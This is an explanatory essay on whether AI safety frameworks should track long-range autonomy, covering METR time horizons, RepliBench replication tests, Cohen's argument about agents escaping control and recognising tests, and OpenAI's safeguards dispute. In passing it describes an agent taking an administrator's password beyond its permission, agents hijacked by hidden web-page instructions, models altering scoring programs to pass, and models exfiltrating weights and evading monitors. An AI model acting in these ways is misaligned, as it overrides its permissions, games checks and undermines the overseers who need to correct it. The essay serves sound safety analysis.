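In its beta framework, OpenAI (2023) wrote that its list of tracked categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and committed to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", catastrophic risks that nobody had yet identified or properly studied. The team running the framework had to watch for such risks and argue for new categories when it found any. The team also sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board, and could ask for a faster decision if a severe risk developed quickly.

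Mowshowitz objects that version 2 of OpenAI's framework no longer mentions unknown unknowns, and that OpenAI now deals with them by revising the framework once they become known. He thinks the old provision was meant to treat them as a threat before anyone had identified them. He had scored GPT-4 Turbo, a November 2023 model, on a scale from 1 (Low) to 4 (Critical), and gave it 2.2 for unknown unknowns, higher than for any of the four named categories.

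That overstates what the beta did. OpenAI never set levels or tests for unknown unknowns, so no finding in that category could have stopped a release by itself. In version 2, OpenAI still reviews its tracked categories periodically and whenever it learns significant new information. Mowshowitz can fairly say that OpenAI replaced an explicit duty to search for new dangers with a weaker commitment to review its list.

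The best reply to the whole argument is that testers can't test for a category without a pathway. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the core question for a safety policy as which specific abilities would leave a developer unprepared to handle its model safely. "Something we haven't thought of" isn't a specific ability. No test result could show whether a model had reached High on unknown dangers, so the company would have to restrict every model or none.

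Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker looking for better capability tests, noted that existing benchmarks cover only some potential risks. Cybench, for example, measures a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability but doesn't directly test whether a model can discover the most valuable zero-days. This arguably supports Mowshowitz, since a model may be dangerous in ways the tests miss. It also suggests that developers would do more good by filling known gaps than by adding a category that has no tests.

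Mowshowitz wants a company that can't yet quantify a risk to set High and Critical thresholds anyway, judge the model qualitatively, and treat it as High if it suspects that the model might qualify. For replication, he would restore the beta's Critical level for a model that can survive and replicate without anyone listing the approaches to use, and would rate a model High if it can do so once someone has listed them. OpenAI's odd wording on replication appears to exclude cases that use any ability covered by the tracked categories. Mowshowitz first read it that way, but says he was told that OpenAI didn't mean it. If so, an agent that hacks its way out of the company could still count, and the replication category is broader than its text suggests.

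He offers much less on long-range autonomy. He considers it a more general problem than OpenAI does, and "more than an enabler of a few particular things", but he proposes no thresholds and remarks that producing it is one of OpenAI's central research goals. He has therefore answered the objection for replication, which has its own pathway, but not for long-range autonomy.

Testers can still look for unforeseen routes by specifying the outcome and letting the agent find the route. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries, or contact agents that they aren't supposed to reach. If one succeeds, OpenAI learns about a hole without anyone having to imagine it beforehand. The tests work because OpenAI knows what counts as success, so they wouldn't reveal a harm that nobody had thought to forbid.

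The possibility of unlisted dangers supports tracking autonomy separately, but mainly as a warning sign. A company that saw a high autonomy score would have reason to examine the model more closely, but it wouldn't know which safeguard to add.

### Autonomy as a common cause

Many kinds of harm are rare partly because they take skilled people a lot of work, and an agent that works unsupervised can replace those people. OpenAI relied on this idea throughout the beta, not only in the section on autonomy. It described carrying out a cyberattack as a scarce skill that people generally learn from experience. It wrote that strong persuasion usually requires significant human effort, and compared even a model of typical persuasiveness to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. It expected that automating the production of biological and other weapons from start to finish would allow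 attacks on an unprecedented scale.

The argument from these observations is that autonomy is a common cause, a single change that raises several risks together:

1. Many pathways to severe harm depend on human labour or skill that is in short supply.
2. Autonomy supplies that labour or skill in many of these pathways at once.
3. A developer that compares each pathway with its own threshold can miss an increase spread across all of them.
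4. So the developer should track autonomy as well as the pathways.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) gives some support to the second premise. It warns that growing capabilities and autonomy could soon make AI's effects far greater, with dangers that include widespread damage to society, deliberate misuse, and people permanently losing control of AI. But the warning covers autonomy and general capabilities together, so it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from autonomy.

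To illustrate the third premise, suppose a company has identified three pathways to severe harm: an attack on a power grid, a fraud that drains a payment system, and the release of a pathogen. Each has a 1% chance of causing severe harm in a given year, and the company tracks any pathway whose chance reaches 2.5%. The company then builds a more autonomous agent, which doubles the chance for each pathway.

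| Chance of severe harm in a year (invented) | Before | After | Tracking threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid attack | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Payment fraud | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Pathogen release | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| At least one of the three | about 3.0% | about 5.9% | None |

If the three pathways are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99³ before the change and 1 − 0.98³ after it. The total has roughly doubled, but no pathway has crossed its threshold, so the company does nothing. Looking at autonomy directly would have shown that it added about 2.9 percentage points, more than the 2.5% the company considers worth tracking in a single pathway. With only two pathways, autonomy would have added about 2.0 points, which is below 2.5%. The case for tracking a common cause therefore depends on how many pathways it affects.

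A defender of the present system can reply that each pathway's estimate can include autonomy. In assessing cybersecurity, OpenAI's experts can consider what the model could do alone as well as what it could do for a hacker. OpenAI already did this when it placed Astra at Critical. If the assessors in every category do the same, a separate autonomy category adds no information about those pathways.

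This reply is correct about the estimates, but it doesn't fix the example, because the 2% figures already include autonomy. The company misses the increase because it has no limit on the combined risk. A limit of 5% would have allowed the old agent and caught the new one. It would also catch increases from other causes that raise several risks at once, such as a large fall in the cost of running models, which an autonomy category would miss.

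Real frameworks are harder to correct this way because they don't assign probabilities. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, and an ability to help novices with pathogens can't be added to an ability to attack hardened networks. In the beta, OpenAI acknowledged that its categories were "likely to interact with each other" and said it had grouped risks partly for operational efficiency. Its commitments applied as soon as any one category rose. That is a cautious response to a sharp rise in one category, but a model just below High in every category would trigger none of the High safeguards.

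The example also assumes that autonomy raises every risk by the same factor. A software agent that can work for a month probably helps a fraudster more than it helps someone who has to grow a pathogen by hand. If autonomy tripled the risk of fraud and hardly affected the other two risks, the risk of fraud would reach 3%, and the ordinary threshold would catch it. A company would miss the increase only if autonomy had moderate effects on many pathways, and nobody has shown that this is usual.

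The common-cause argument supports broader threat models and some way of judging risks in combination. Justifying a separate category also requires Mowshowitz's argument that autonomy makes unlisted harms more likely, because a total of the known risks cannot include a pathway that nobody has identified.

### Safeguards against a model that acts alone

Many of a developer's safeguards are designed to stop malicious users. A refusal works when someone makes a harmful request, and an account ban works when that person is a customer. But a model can start a harmful sequence of actions on its own while carrying out a harmless request, and then there may be no harmful request to refuse or malicious user to ban. The argument is that if a developer's existing risk categories lead it to build safeguards against users, it needs an autonomy category so that it also builds them against the model.

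Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a slow database. The agent finds that it lacks permission to change the settings, searches the company's files for an administrator's password, and logs in with it. The request was innocent, so closing the engineer's account would punish the victim. A limit on the files the agent could open might have helped, or a monitor that stopped it when it began looking for passwords.

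OpenAI accepts much of this. In an appendix to version 2 that Mowshowitz quotes, it says that several tracked capabilities are dangerous when a model can carry out a severe harm autonomously, "whether due to misalignment or subversion by an adversary". But of the safeguards it lists for the tracked categories, only those for cybersecurity include protection against misalignment. (The misalignment report attached to long-range autonomy is a separate requirement.) Mowshowitz thinks that a model with dangerous biological or self-improvement abilities should need the same safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary more favourable to version 2 overall, makes the same observation about cybersecurity and calls the suggested safeguards against misalignment inadequate.

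The commentary nevertheless considers version 2 a large improvement on the beta, because OpenAI now gives prominence to misalignment in models it uses internally. In the beta, OpenAI had asked for reliable evidence that a model with Critical capability wouldn't begin Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. OpenAI dropped autonomy as a tracked category in the same revision that strengthened its protection against misaligned models, which shows that a developer can strengthen that protection without tracking autonomy.

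The main reply to this argument is that the safeguards are for a model that does what nobody intended, which is a problem of misalignment, not autonomy. A threshold based on length of unsupervised work would catch an agent that works alone for a month and does exactly what its user wants, but miss one that wipes a company's records with its second command. Some developers have therefore addressed misalignment more directly. Google DeepMind (2025) added protocols for models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down, and OpenAI lists loss of control among the risks in its Frontier Governance Framework.

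The two sets of safeguards also overlap more than the argument suggests. OpenAI notes in the same appendix that training a model to resist misuse, and monitoring how people use it, can limit what a misaligned model does with its own abilities or with those of another model. A monitor that recognises an attack on a bank can stop it whether a criminal or the model came up with it. Account bans are the clearest example of a misuse safeguard that doesn't carry over to a misaligned model.

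But misalignment doesn't account for everything that can go wrong when an agent works alone. Mowshowitz criticises the division of risks into malicious users and misaligned models because it leaves out mistakes and dangers that arise among multiple agents. A well-meaning agent that misreads its instructions in the first hour can build on the error for a week if nobody checks its work. An outsider can also hijack an obedient agent by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. If one page in 10,000 could hijack the agent, its chance of being hijacked would be about 0.1% after ten pages and nearly 10% after a thousand. In both cases the danger grows with the length of unsupervised work, even though the model's aims haven't changed.

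These are real harms of autonomy, but most fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. For a mistake or a hijacking to kill thousands of people, the agent would also need a dangerous ability or access to something like a power grid.

Tracking misalignment instead is also difficult because developers can't measure a model's inclinations very reliably. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. When evidence about inclinations is weak, the safety argument has to rely more on evidence about ability, which is another reason to measure autonomy routinely. But the measurements could inform safeguards for the existing categories, so this is a stronger argument for adding the misaligned model to each threat model than for creating a new category.

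### Agents that nobody can safely test

Tracking a risk category depends on tests. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that tests are unlikely to uncover the worst tendencies of long-term planning agents. They define these as algorithms designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

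The definition is based on what designers build a system to do, not on how long the system acts without supervision, so the class only partly overlaps with long-range autonomy. A long-term planning agent could write a ten-year plan and leave people to carry out every step, while an agent that imitates how human programmers behave might work for a week without weighing plans by their long-term results.

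The argument for regulating the class has three premises:

1. A sufficiently capable long-term planning agent has an incentive to escape human control if it gets the chance.
2. Developers can't rely on tests to find out whether a particular agent would take that chance.
3. Nobody has another way of establishing that such an agent is safe.
4. So developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind until someone finds one.

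The first premise comes from reinforcement learning. People who control the reward that an agent learns to collect can withhold it. An agent that cares only about collecting as much reward as possible over a long period would do better if it controlled the reward and nobody could interfere. Cohen and colleagues say that the incentive to deceive people and thwart their control applies to long-term planning agents more generally, because people can get in the way of other long-term goals too.

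On the podcast, Cohen set out the assumptions behind an earlier, more technical version of the argument, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, which he wrote with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. The paper assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as a person does. It also assumes that the agent acts rationally under uncertainty, and gathers information when the information is worth more than what it must give up to get it. The agent can't rule out in advance that tampering with the channel that delivers its reward would bring high reward, and it wouldn't have to give up an extreme amount to experiment with that channel. If these assumptions hold and such an agent could take over human infrastructure, Cohen concludes that it probably would. It would then keep using resources to reduce the remaining chance of interruption, which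 never falls to zero, and human extinction would be a likely side effect.

Cohen has proposed an agent that wouldn't behave like this, which he calls "Boxed Myopic AI". It talks to a person in a sealed room and is designed to maximize only the reward it collects before the door opens. Its advice can't affect the outside world until that period is over, so it gains nothing by seizing power there. The design would be inconvenient for business, because the agent couldn't interact with the economy at high speed. It also shows that Cohen's worry is about how far ahead an agent's goals reach, since even a brilliant agent would be safe in this respect if its goals ended with the conversation.

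The second premise is that testing poses a dilemma. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley centre where Cohen was a research fellow, asks how anyone can find out whether a system would bypass human control without giving it the opportunity to do so. If testers offer a real opportunity, the agent may succeed, but if they offer a fake one, a capable agent may recognise the test and behave well until its release. Cohen adds that success with weaker agents would prove little, because even after several years and hundreds of papers showing that such tests work, the method would still fail on the first agent that recognised the test.

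This affects how to interpret reassuring results, including OpenAI's finding that Astra never attacked the decoys in its simulated environment. A model with no tendency to attack them would produce that result, but so would one that recognised the simulation. The result is still some evidence of safety, since failing would have shown that the model was dangerous, but a pass is weaker evidence the better a model is at recognising tests.

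Cohen and colleagues propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting and controls on production. They would write the definition of these agents into law and use proxies to decide which ones are capable enough to ban. One proxy would be a list of abilities that suggest an agent could escape control and take over infrastructure, combined with estimates of the training and computing power needed to produce such an agent. Systems that purely imitate people would be exempt, and governments would relax the rules as researchers learned how to make long-term planners safe.

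The most practical objection is that a ban would stop useful and harmless agents, which Cohen concedes. He isn't optimistic that anyone can draw a tight boundary around the dangerous agents, but he thinks waiting for one would be too dangerous. How much would be lost depends on the proxies, which were still rough in 2024. For training compute, Cohen suggested exempting systems below some number of operations, but his exponent ranged from the twenties to the thirties, so the highest figures were billions of times the lowest. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) argues against using compute to measure risk and proposes regulating agents by how far they operate autonomously. Better tools or a longer running time can also let the same model carry out longer plans without any change in its training compute.

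The exemption for imitation raises a similar problem. Cohen described the chatbots of 2024 as technically reinforcement learners but weak ones, because most of their ability came from imitating human text. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a more important part of training, so fewer leading models would now qualify as pure imitators. Those models have not necessarily become long-term planners in Cohen's sense, because a company can reward a model for fixing bugs without producing a system that plans beyond the current bug.

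Other critics dismiss the whole argument as speculation. Cohen complains that academics often say this without finding fault with either of his main steps: that very advanced reinforcement learners will probably be good at maximising reward, and that truly maximising reward requires removing threats to it. A more specific objection to the first step is that an agent trained with reward may learn habits that happened to earn reward during training, without ever making reward its goal. Such an agent could become extremely competent and still not try to seize the reward channel. The argument about testing would still hold, though less strongly, since an agent with some other long-term goal might also have reasons to pass its tests and hide its real aims.

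Critics can also fairly object that a ban based on an untestable danger could last forever, because no test result could show an agent to be safe. Cohen answers that theory might eventually provide assurance where tests can't, but he says researchers don't yet have even a roadmap for this. Bengio has since proposed avoiding the problem by building a different kind of system. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he recommends "Scientist AIs" that try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, and suggests using them as monitors and guardrails for agents. It's disputed whether a system can model the world that well without acquiring goals.

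This is the strongest of the four arguments for treating some agents as a class of their own, because it locates the danger in long-term planning, whether the agent eventually uses hacking, fraud or something else. But it's a poor fit for a tracked category of the kind OpenAI uses. OpenAI decides on safeguards after testing a model, whereas Cohen and colleagues want to stop developers before they build an agent that testing can't show to be safe. Their approach requires a limit based on an agent's design and training, which would not cover many agents that can work unsupervised for a long time. It also still depends partly on pathways, because to decide which planners are capable enough to ban, they would have to list the abilities an agent needs to escape.

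## How long-range autonomy is measured

Since 2025, the usual measure of long-range autonomy has been METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human would need, so a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take that person two hours.

On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that the time horizon, despite its name, measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can act on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals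 a new problem.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The method, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The first suite had 170. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.
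2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without a usable time, researchers estimate one.
3. The model attempts each task several times as an agent, and METR converts each score into a success or a failure.
4. METR fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1) that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
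5. METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve has this formula:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, lengthening a task from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as lengthening it from ten hours to twenty.

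Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025). Over that period the horizon doubled about every seven months. They also read samples of failed attempts, which give some idea of what improved. An early version of GPT-4 repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while o1, a later model, did so in only 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. This progress bears directly on long-range autonomy, because an agent that can't recover from its own mistakes needs a person to step in.

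### A worked example

METR's first result for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points determine the whole curve. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and 4 hours 49 minutes is 289 minutes, so with natural logarithms the slope is:

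β = ln 4 / ln(289 / 27) ≈ 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.585

With this slope, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1, which gives:

t = 289 / e^(ln 19 / 0.585) ≈ 1.9 minutes

The same curve gives a success rate for any other length:

| Claude Opus 4.5's success rate | Human time for the task | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
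| 95% | About 2 minutes | Extrapolated from the curve |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 63% | 2 hours | Read from the curve |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 20% | About 52 hours | Extrapolated from the curve |

The top and bottom rows deserve much less trust than the others. Kwa and colleagues say they couldn't confidently measure horizons at rates as high as 95% with the tasks they had. Broken tasks are one difficulty, since a model can't score 95% on a set in which one task in ten is impossible. Another is the shape of the curve, which assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models without that assumption and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for the models. That is almost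 exactly the range between the calculated 95% and 80% horizons. If moving from 27-minute to 2-minute tasks barely helps the model, its real 95% horizon may be shorter than calculated.

The two horizons METR did estimate are also far apart. In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizons were four to six times as long as the 80% horizons, but for Opus 4.5 the ratio is nearly eleven. Its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, so its record 50% horizon came from doing better on long tasks, while its reliability on medium-length ones had hardly changed.

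### Harms that need one success and harms that need many

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address reliable performance at all. This is a good objection for a company deciding whether to trust an agent with its accounts. It has less force for some of the harms in safety frameworks, because a criminal who attacks a hundred companies may need only one attack to work.

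For this kind of harm, the bottom of the table matters most. If an agent has a 20% chance of completing a 52-hour attack, ten attempts would give it an 89% chance of succeeding at least once if they were independent, but repeated attempts at one task are far from independent. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts at a task in the second group would achieve nothing. An attacker gains more by trying many targets, although each failure may alert the defenders.

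Other harms, such as replication, require an agent to keep succeeding for months, and a single mistake could expose it. If the agent has to complete 50 steps and any failure ends the attempt, a 95% success rate at each step gives it about an 8% chance of finishing, while a 99% rate gives it about a 61% chance. For replication, the horizon at 95% or 99% would therefore be more useful to developers than the one at 50%, but METR can't measure it well.

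### Models at the edge of the test

METR can estimate a model's horizon precisely only if its suite contains tasks that the model fails. In January, METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 31 long tasks instead of 14. It had timed humans on only five of those 31. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR described even this suite as nearly saturated.

Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that month, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the interval is wide because the model solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, which left METR with little basis for an upper limit. Cotra (2026) works at METR and thought the result showed her own forecasts were too conservative, but she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*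 that she didn't take the 12 hours literally.

In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The result is a lower bound, consistent with a horizon of 17 hours or of several hundred.

Cheating makes the longest time horizons even harder to measure. An agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the work, for instance by changing the scoring program. METR looks for such attempts with software and by hand, but it still has to decide how to count them. Depending on that decision, the 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task honestly, when it may simply have found a quicker way to pass, but counting it as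 a success credits the model with work it didn't do. However the attempts are counted, safety testers would want to know that a model can cheat a scorer.

The human times are also uncertain. METR's standard analysis treats each one as exactly known, but *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) drops that assumption. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account would raise them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that shifts all the models' horizons together does not change the trend. Kwa and colleagues also have more confidence in the trend than in any one model's horizon. This uncertainty therefore matters less for forecasting than for applying a threshold such as "eight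 hours", which depends on an individual model's horizon.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they are "getting harder to measure". The update included tasks much longer than those in the original suite, and some that were more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks can therefore extend the scale, but they do not establish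 how far success on checkable work carries over to other work.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have a result that software can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin considers them too unrealistic to support conclusions about AI replacing workers. He lists several differences from ordinary work, most of which METR had already pointed out. The agents don't compete or cooperate with anyone, they rarely have to economise on a limited resource, and their mistakes seldom have serious consequences. A real attack on a bank differs in all of these ways. The bank's security staff react, and one careless command can reveal the intruder. A time horizon measured on METR's tasks may therefore overstate how long an agent could keep up such an attack, though mistakes might matter no more against a badly defended target than they do in the benchmark.

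The human times come mostly from people who were new to the project. In a small test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it, and the models' performance matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work for a new hire.

Horizons also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating computers through graphical interfaces. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. OpenAI uses TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, as a proxy for long-range autonomy. Because horizons differ between fields, a good score on it doesn't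 show how long an agent could keep deceiving a bank employee.

Companies' records of their own work offer a partial check. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's coding agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures suggest that the agents succeed half the time on tasks of around two hours, far below the 16 hours or more that METR reported for Mythos Preview. Success rates also varied widely by type of work. The agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs but in only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

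The technology writer Ramez Naam draws the strongest conclusions from this gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates the 80% horizon on real internal work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty assignments and tools, and about 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that projections from the benchmark are 33 and 41 times too high. Part of that difference arises because, as METR itself cautions, an expert on a project may need only a tenth of the time an outsider takes. Naam also compares the companies' figures with horizons inferred from a general index of AI capability, not measured by METR. And OpenAI warns that its employees may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, which would obscure any trend. His evidence is good reason to doubt that a 16-hour horizon means 16 hours of ordinary expert work, but it doesn't show that the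 benchmark overstates every danger by the same factor, because neither company was recording attacks or fraud.

METR has also tried measuring autonomy in money instead of hours. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement; the agent is cheaper below that budget and the human above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spent very roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. Six models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the best improved the record by about 1.5%. This measure is useful for a safety framework because it includes cost, which affects how many people could afford to run a dangerous agent. So far it covers only one contest, and METR calls its estimate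 of the human cost very uncertain.

### RepliBench and the steps of replication

A time horizon combines many skills into one number. RepliBench, the replication benchmark that Mowshowitz cited, instead tests the skills in one pathway separately. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, created it in 2025. The benchmark divides replication into four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of the company, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping that copy running for a long time. It tests these abilities with 86 tasks in 20 families.

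Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models in the first round. It scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. This score counts a task as solved if any one of ten attempts works, so it reflects what the model can do occasionally more than what it does reliably. The models could rent servers and copy weights out past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks at cloud companies and banks, and with setting up copies that would keep working. The institute concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication yet but were improving quickly. By the end of 2025, it was reporting success rates above 60% for two leading models on its replication tests.

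METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon at about an hour. That figure alone doesn't show that identity checks would be an obstacle, or that copying weights past weak security would not. Developers can act on RepliBench's results, for example by improving the kinds of security their model can get past. Those results are harder to combine into a verdict. A model that completes each of four stages 80% of the time would complete all four in about 41% of attempts if the stages were independent. In practice, the result of one stage affects the next, and passing every stage separately doesn't show that an agent could run the whole operation while people tried to stop it.

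### What a model can do and what people let it do

Time horizons and RepliBench both measure capability. How much autonomy an agent has in use also depends on the people who deploy it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the model's capability. Its five levels describe the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs the work. At successively higher levels, the user is a collaborator, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, an approver needed only for certain decisions, and finally an observer. A developer can place a weak model at the highest level, where it will often fail, or a strong one at the lowest.

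Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how far the two can diverge. The company studied how long Claude Code, its coding agent, worked between one message from the user and the next. The median was about 45 seconds. Among the longest 0.1% of these stretches, the typical length nearly doubled from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that users were also growing more willing to leave the agent alone. (These are minutes of the agent's working time, so they can't be set directly against METR's hours of human time.)

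New users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have stopped approving each action and started watching for problems, which is roughly the move from approver to observer.

At OpenAI, agents' working time rose from 4 hours to about 46 hours per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running sixteen or more. Nobody can follow every step of even four agents. Other firms are slower to hand over control, as *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026) observes in its discussion of the Mythos Preview result.

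Developers have good reason to put capability tests first in their safety frameworks, because people can grant a model autonomy after release by changing a setting, and the developer may not get another chance to test it. But supervision is one of the main defences against a misaligned model. Records of how closely people supervise their agents would show whether that defence is weakening, even when no new model is released.

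### Choosing a threshold

None of these measurements identifies the task length at which severe harm becomes possible. Suppose security experts estimate that a devastating attack on a power grid would take four skilled people six weeks, or about 960 hours of work. A developer couldn't just set its threshold at 960 hours, because the same attack could justify a threshold anywhere from an hour to several weeks. Much of the work might split into parts that separate agents could do at the same time, and the longest part that can't be split might take 40 hours. If a criminal could help the agent whenever it got stuck, a horizon of an hour or two might be enough. The developer would also have to choose a success rate and measure the horizon on hacking against live defenders instead of on ordinary software tasks.

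Some thresholds avoid this problem because their numbers are tied to a threat model. Anthropic has set one at the point where AI lets it make two years of research progress in one, because research that fast could outpace oversight. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic plans to be monitoring all of its internal AI development, and to have made its AI harder to steal, by the time it reaches that threshold. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is also tied to a threat model, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released outside the company that met it.

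A threshold based on a threat model can still be hard to measure against. In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and estimated that by October progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its plausible range, 1.3 to 3 times, included values on both sides of the threshold. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version. Cotra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Still, the dispute was at least about a threshold with a known purpose, and Anthropic had said in advance what it would do on reaching it.

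A threshold that triggers only a closer look, such as Meta's two-hour mark for software tasks, can be much less precise, because setting it too low leads only to some unnecessary testing. The success rate still matters, though. On the curve above, Claude Opus 4.5 completes two-hour tasks 63% of the time, and it is up to Meta whether that counts as doing them "consistently". This question no longer matters for the most capable models, since Naam estimates Mythos Preview's horizon at four hours even at 80% success.

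## Autonomy as a condition on another risk: the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI has no threshold for long-range autonomy, but it says one of the safeguards in its Preparedness Framework applies only to models with that ability. It took this position in February 2026, when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping a required safeguard and so breaking a California law. The dispute is partly about wording, but it also raises the question of what a company should assume about an ability it can't yet measure.

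### Two readings of one rule

For each capability threshold in the framework, OpenAI lists the ability, the severe harm it could lead to, and the safeguards. For High capability in cybersecurity, the safeguards include the instruction "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment, though OpenAI doesn't specify how much use inside the company counts as large-scale. Such safeguards could include a monitor that blocks an agent's harmful actions, or a rule that a person must approve potentially harmful ones.

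In that row, long-range autonomy appears only in the column on harm, where OpenAI describes two dangers. First, criminals could use the model to automate attacks and launch far more of them. Second, if a model could get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitors, that ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could leave the company unable to manage any other risk.

The Midas Project defends the unconditional reading, under which every model with High cyber capability needs the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI defends the conditional reading, under which such a model needs them only if it also has long-range autonomy.

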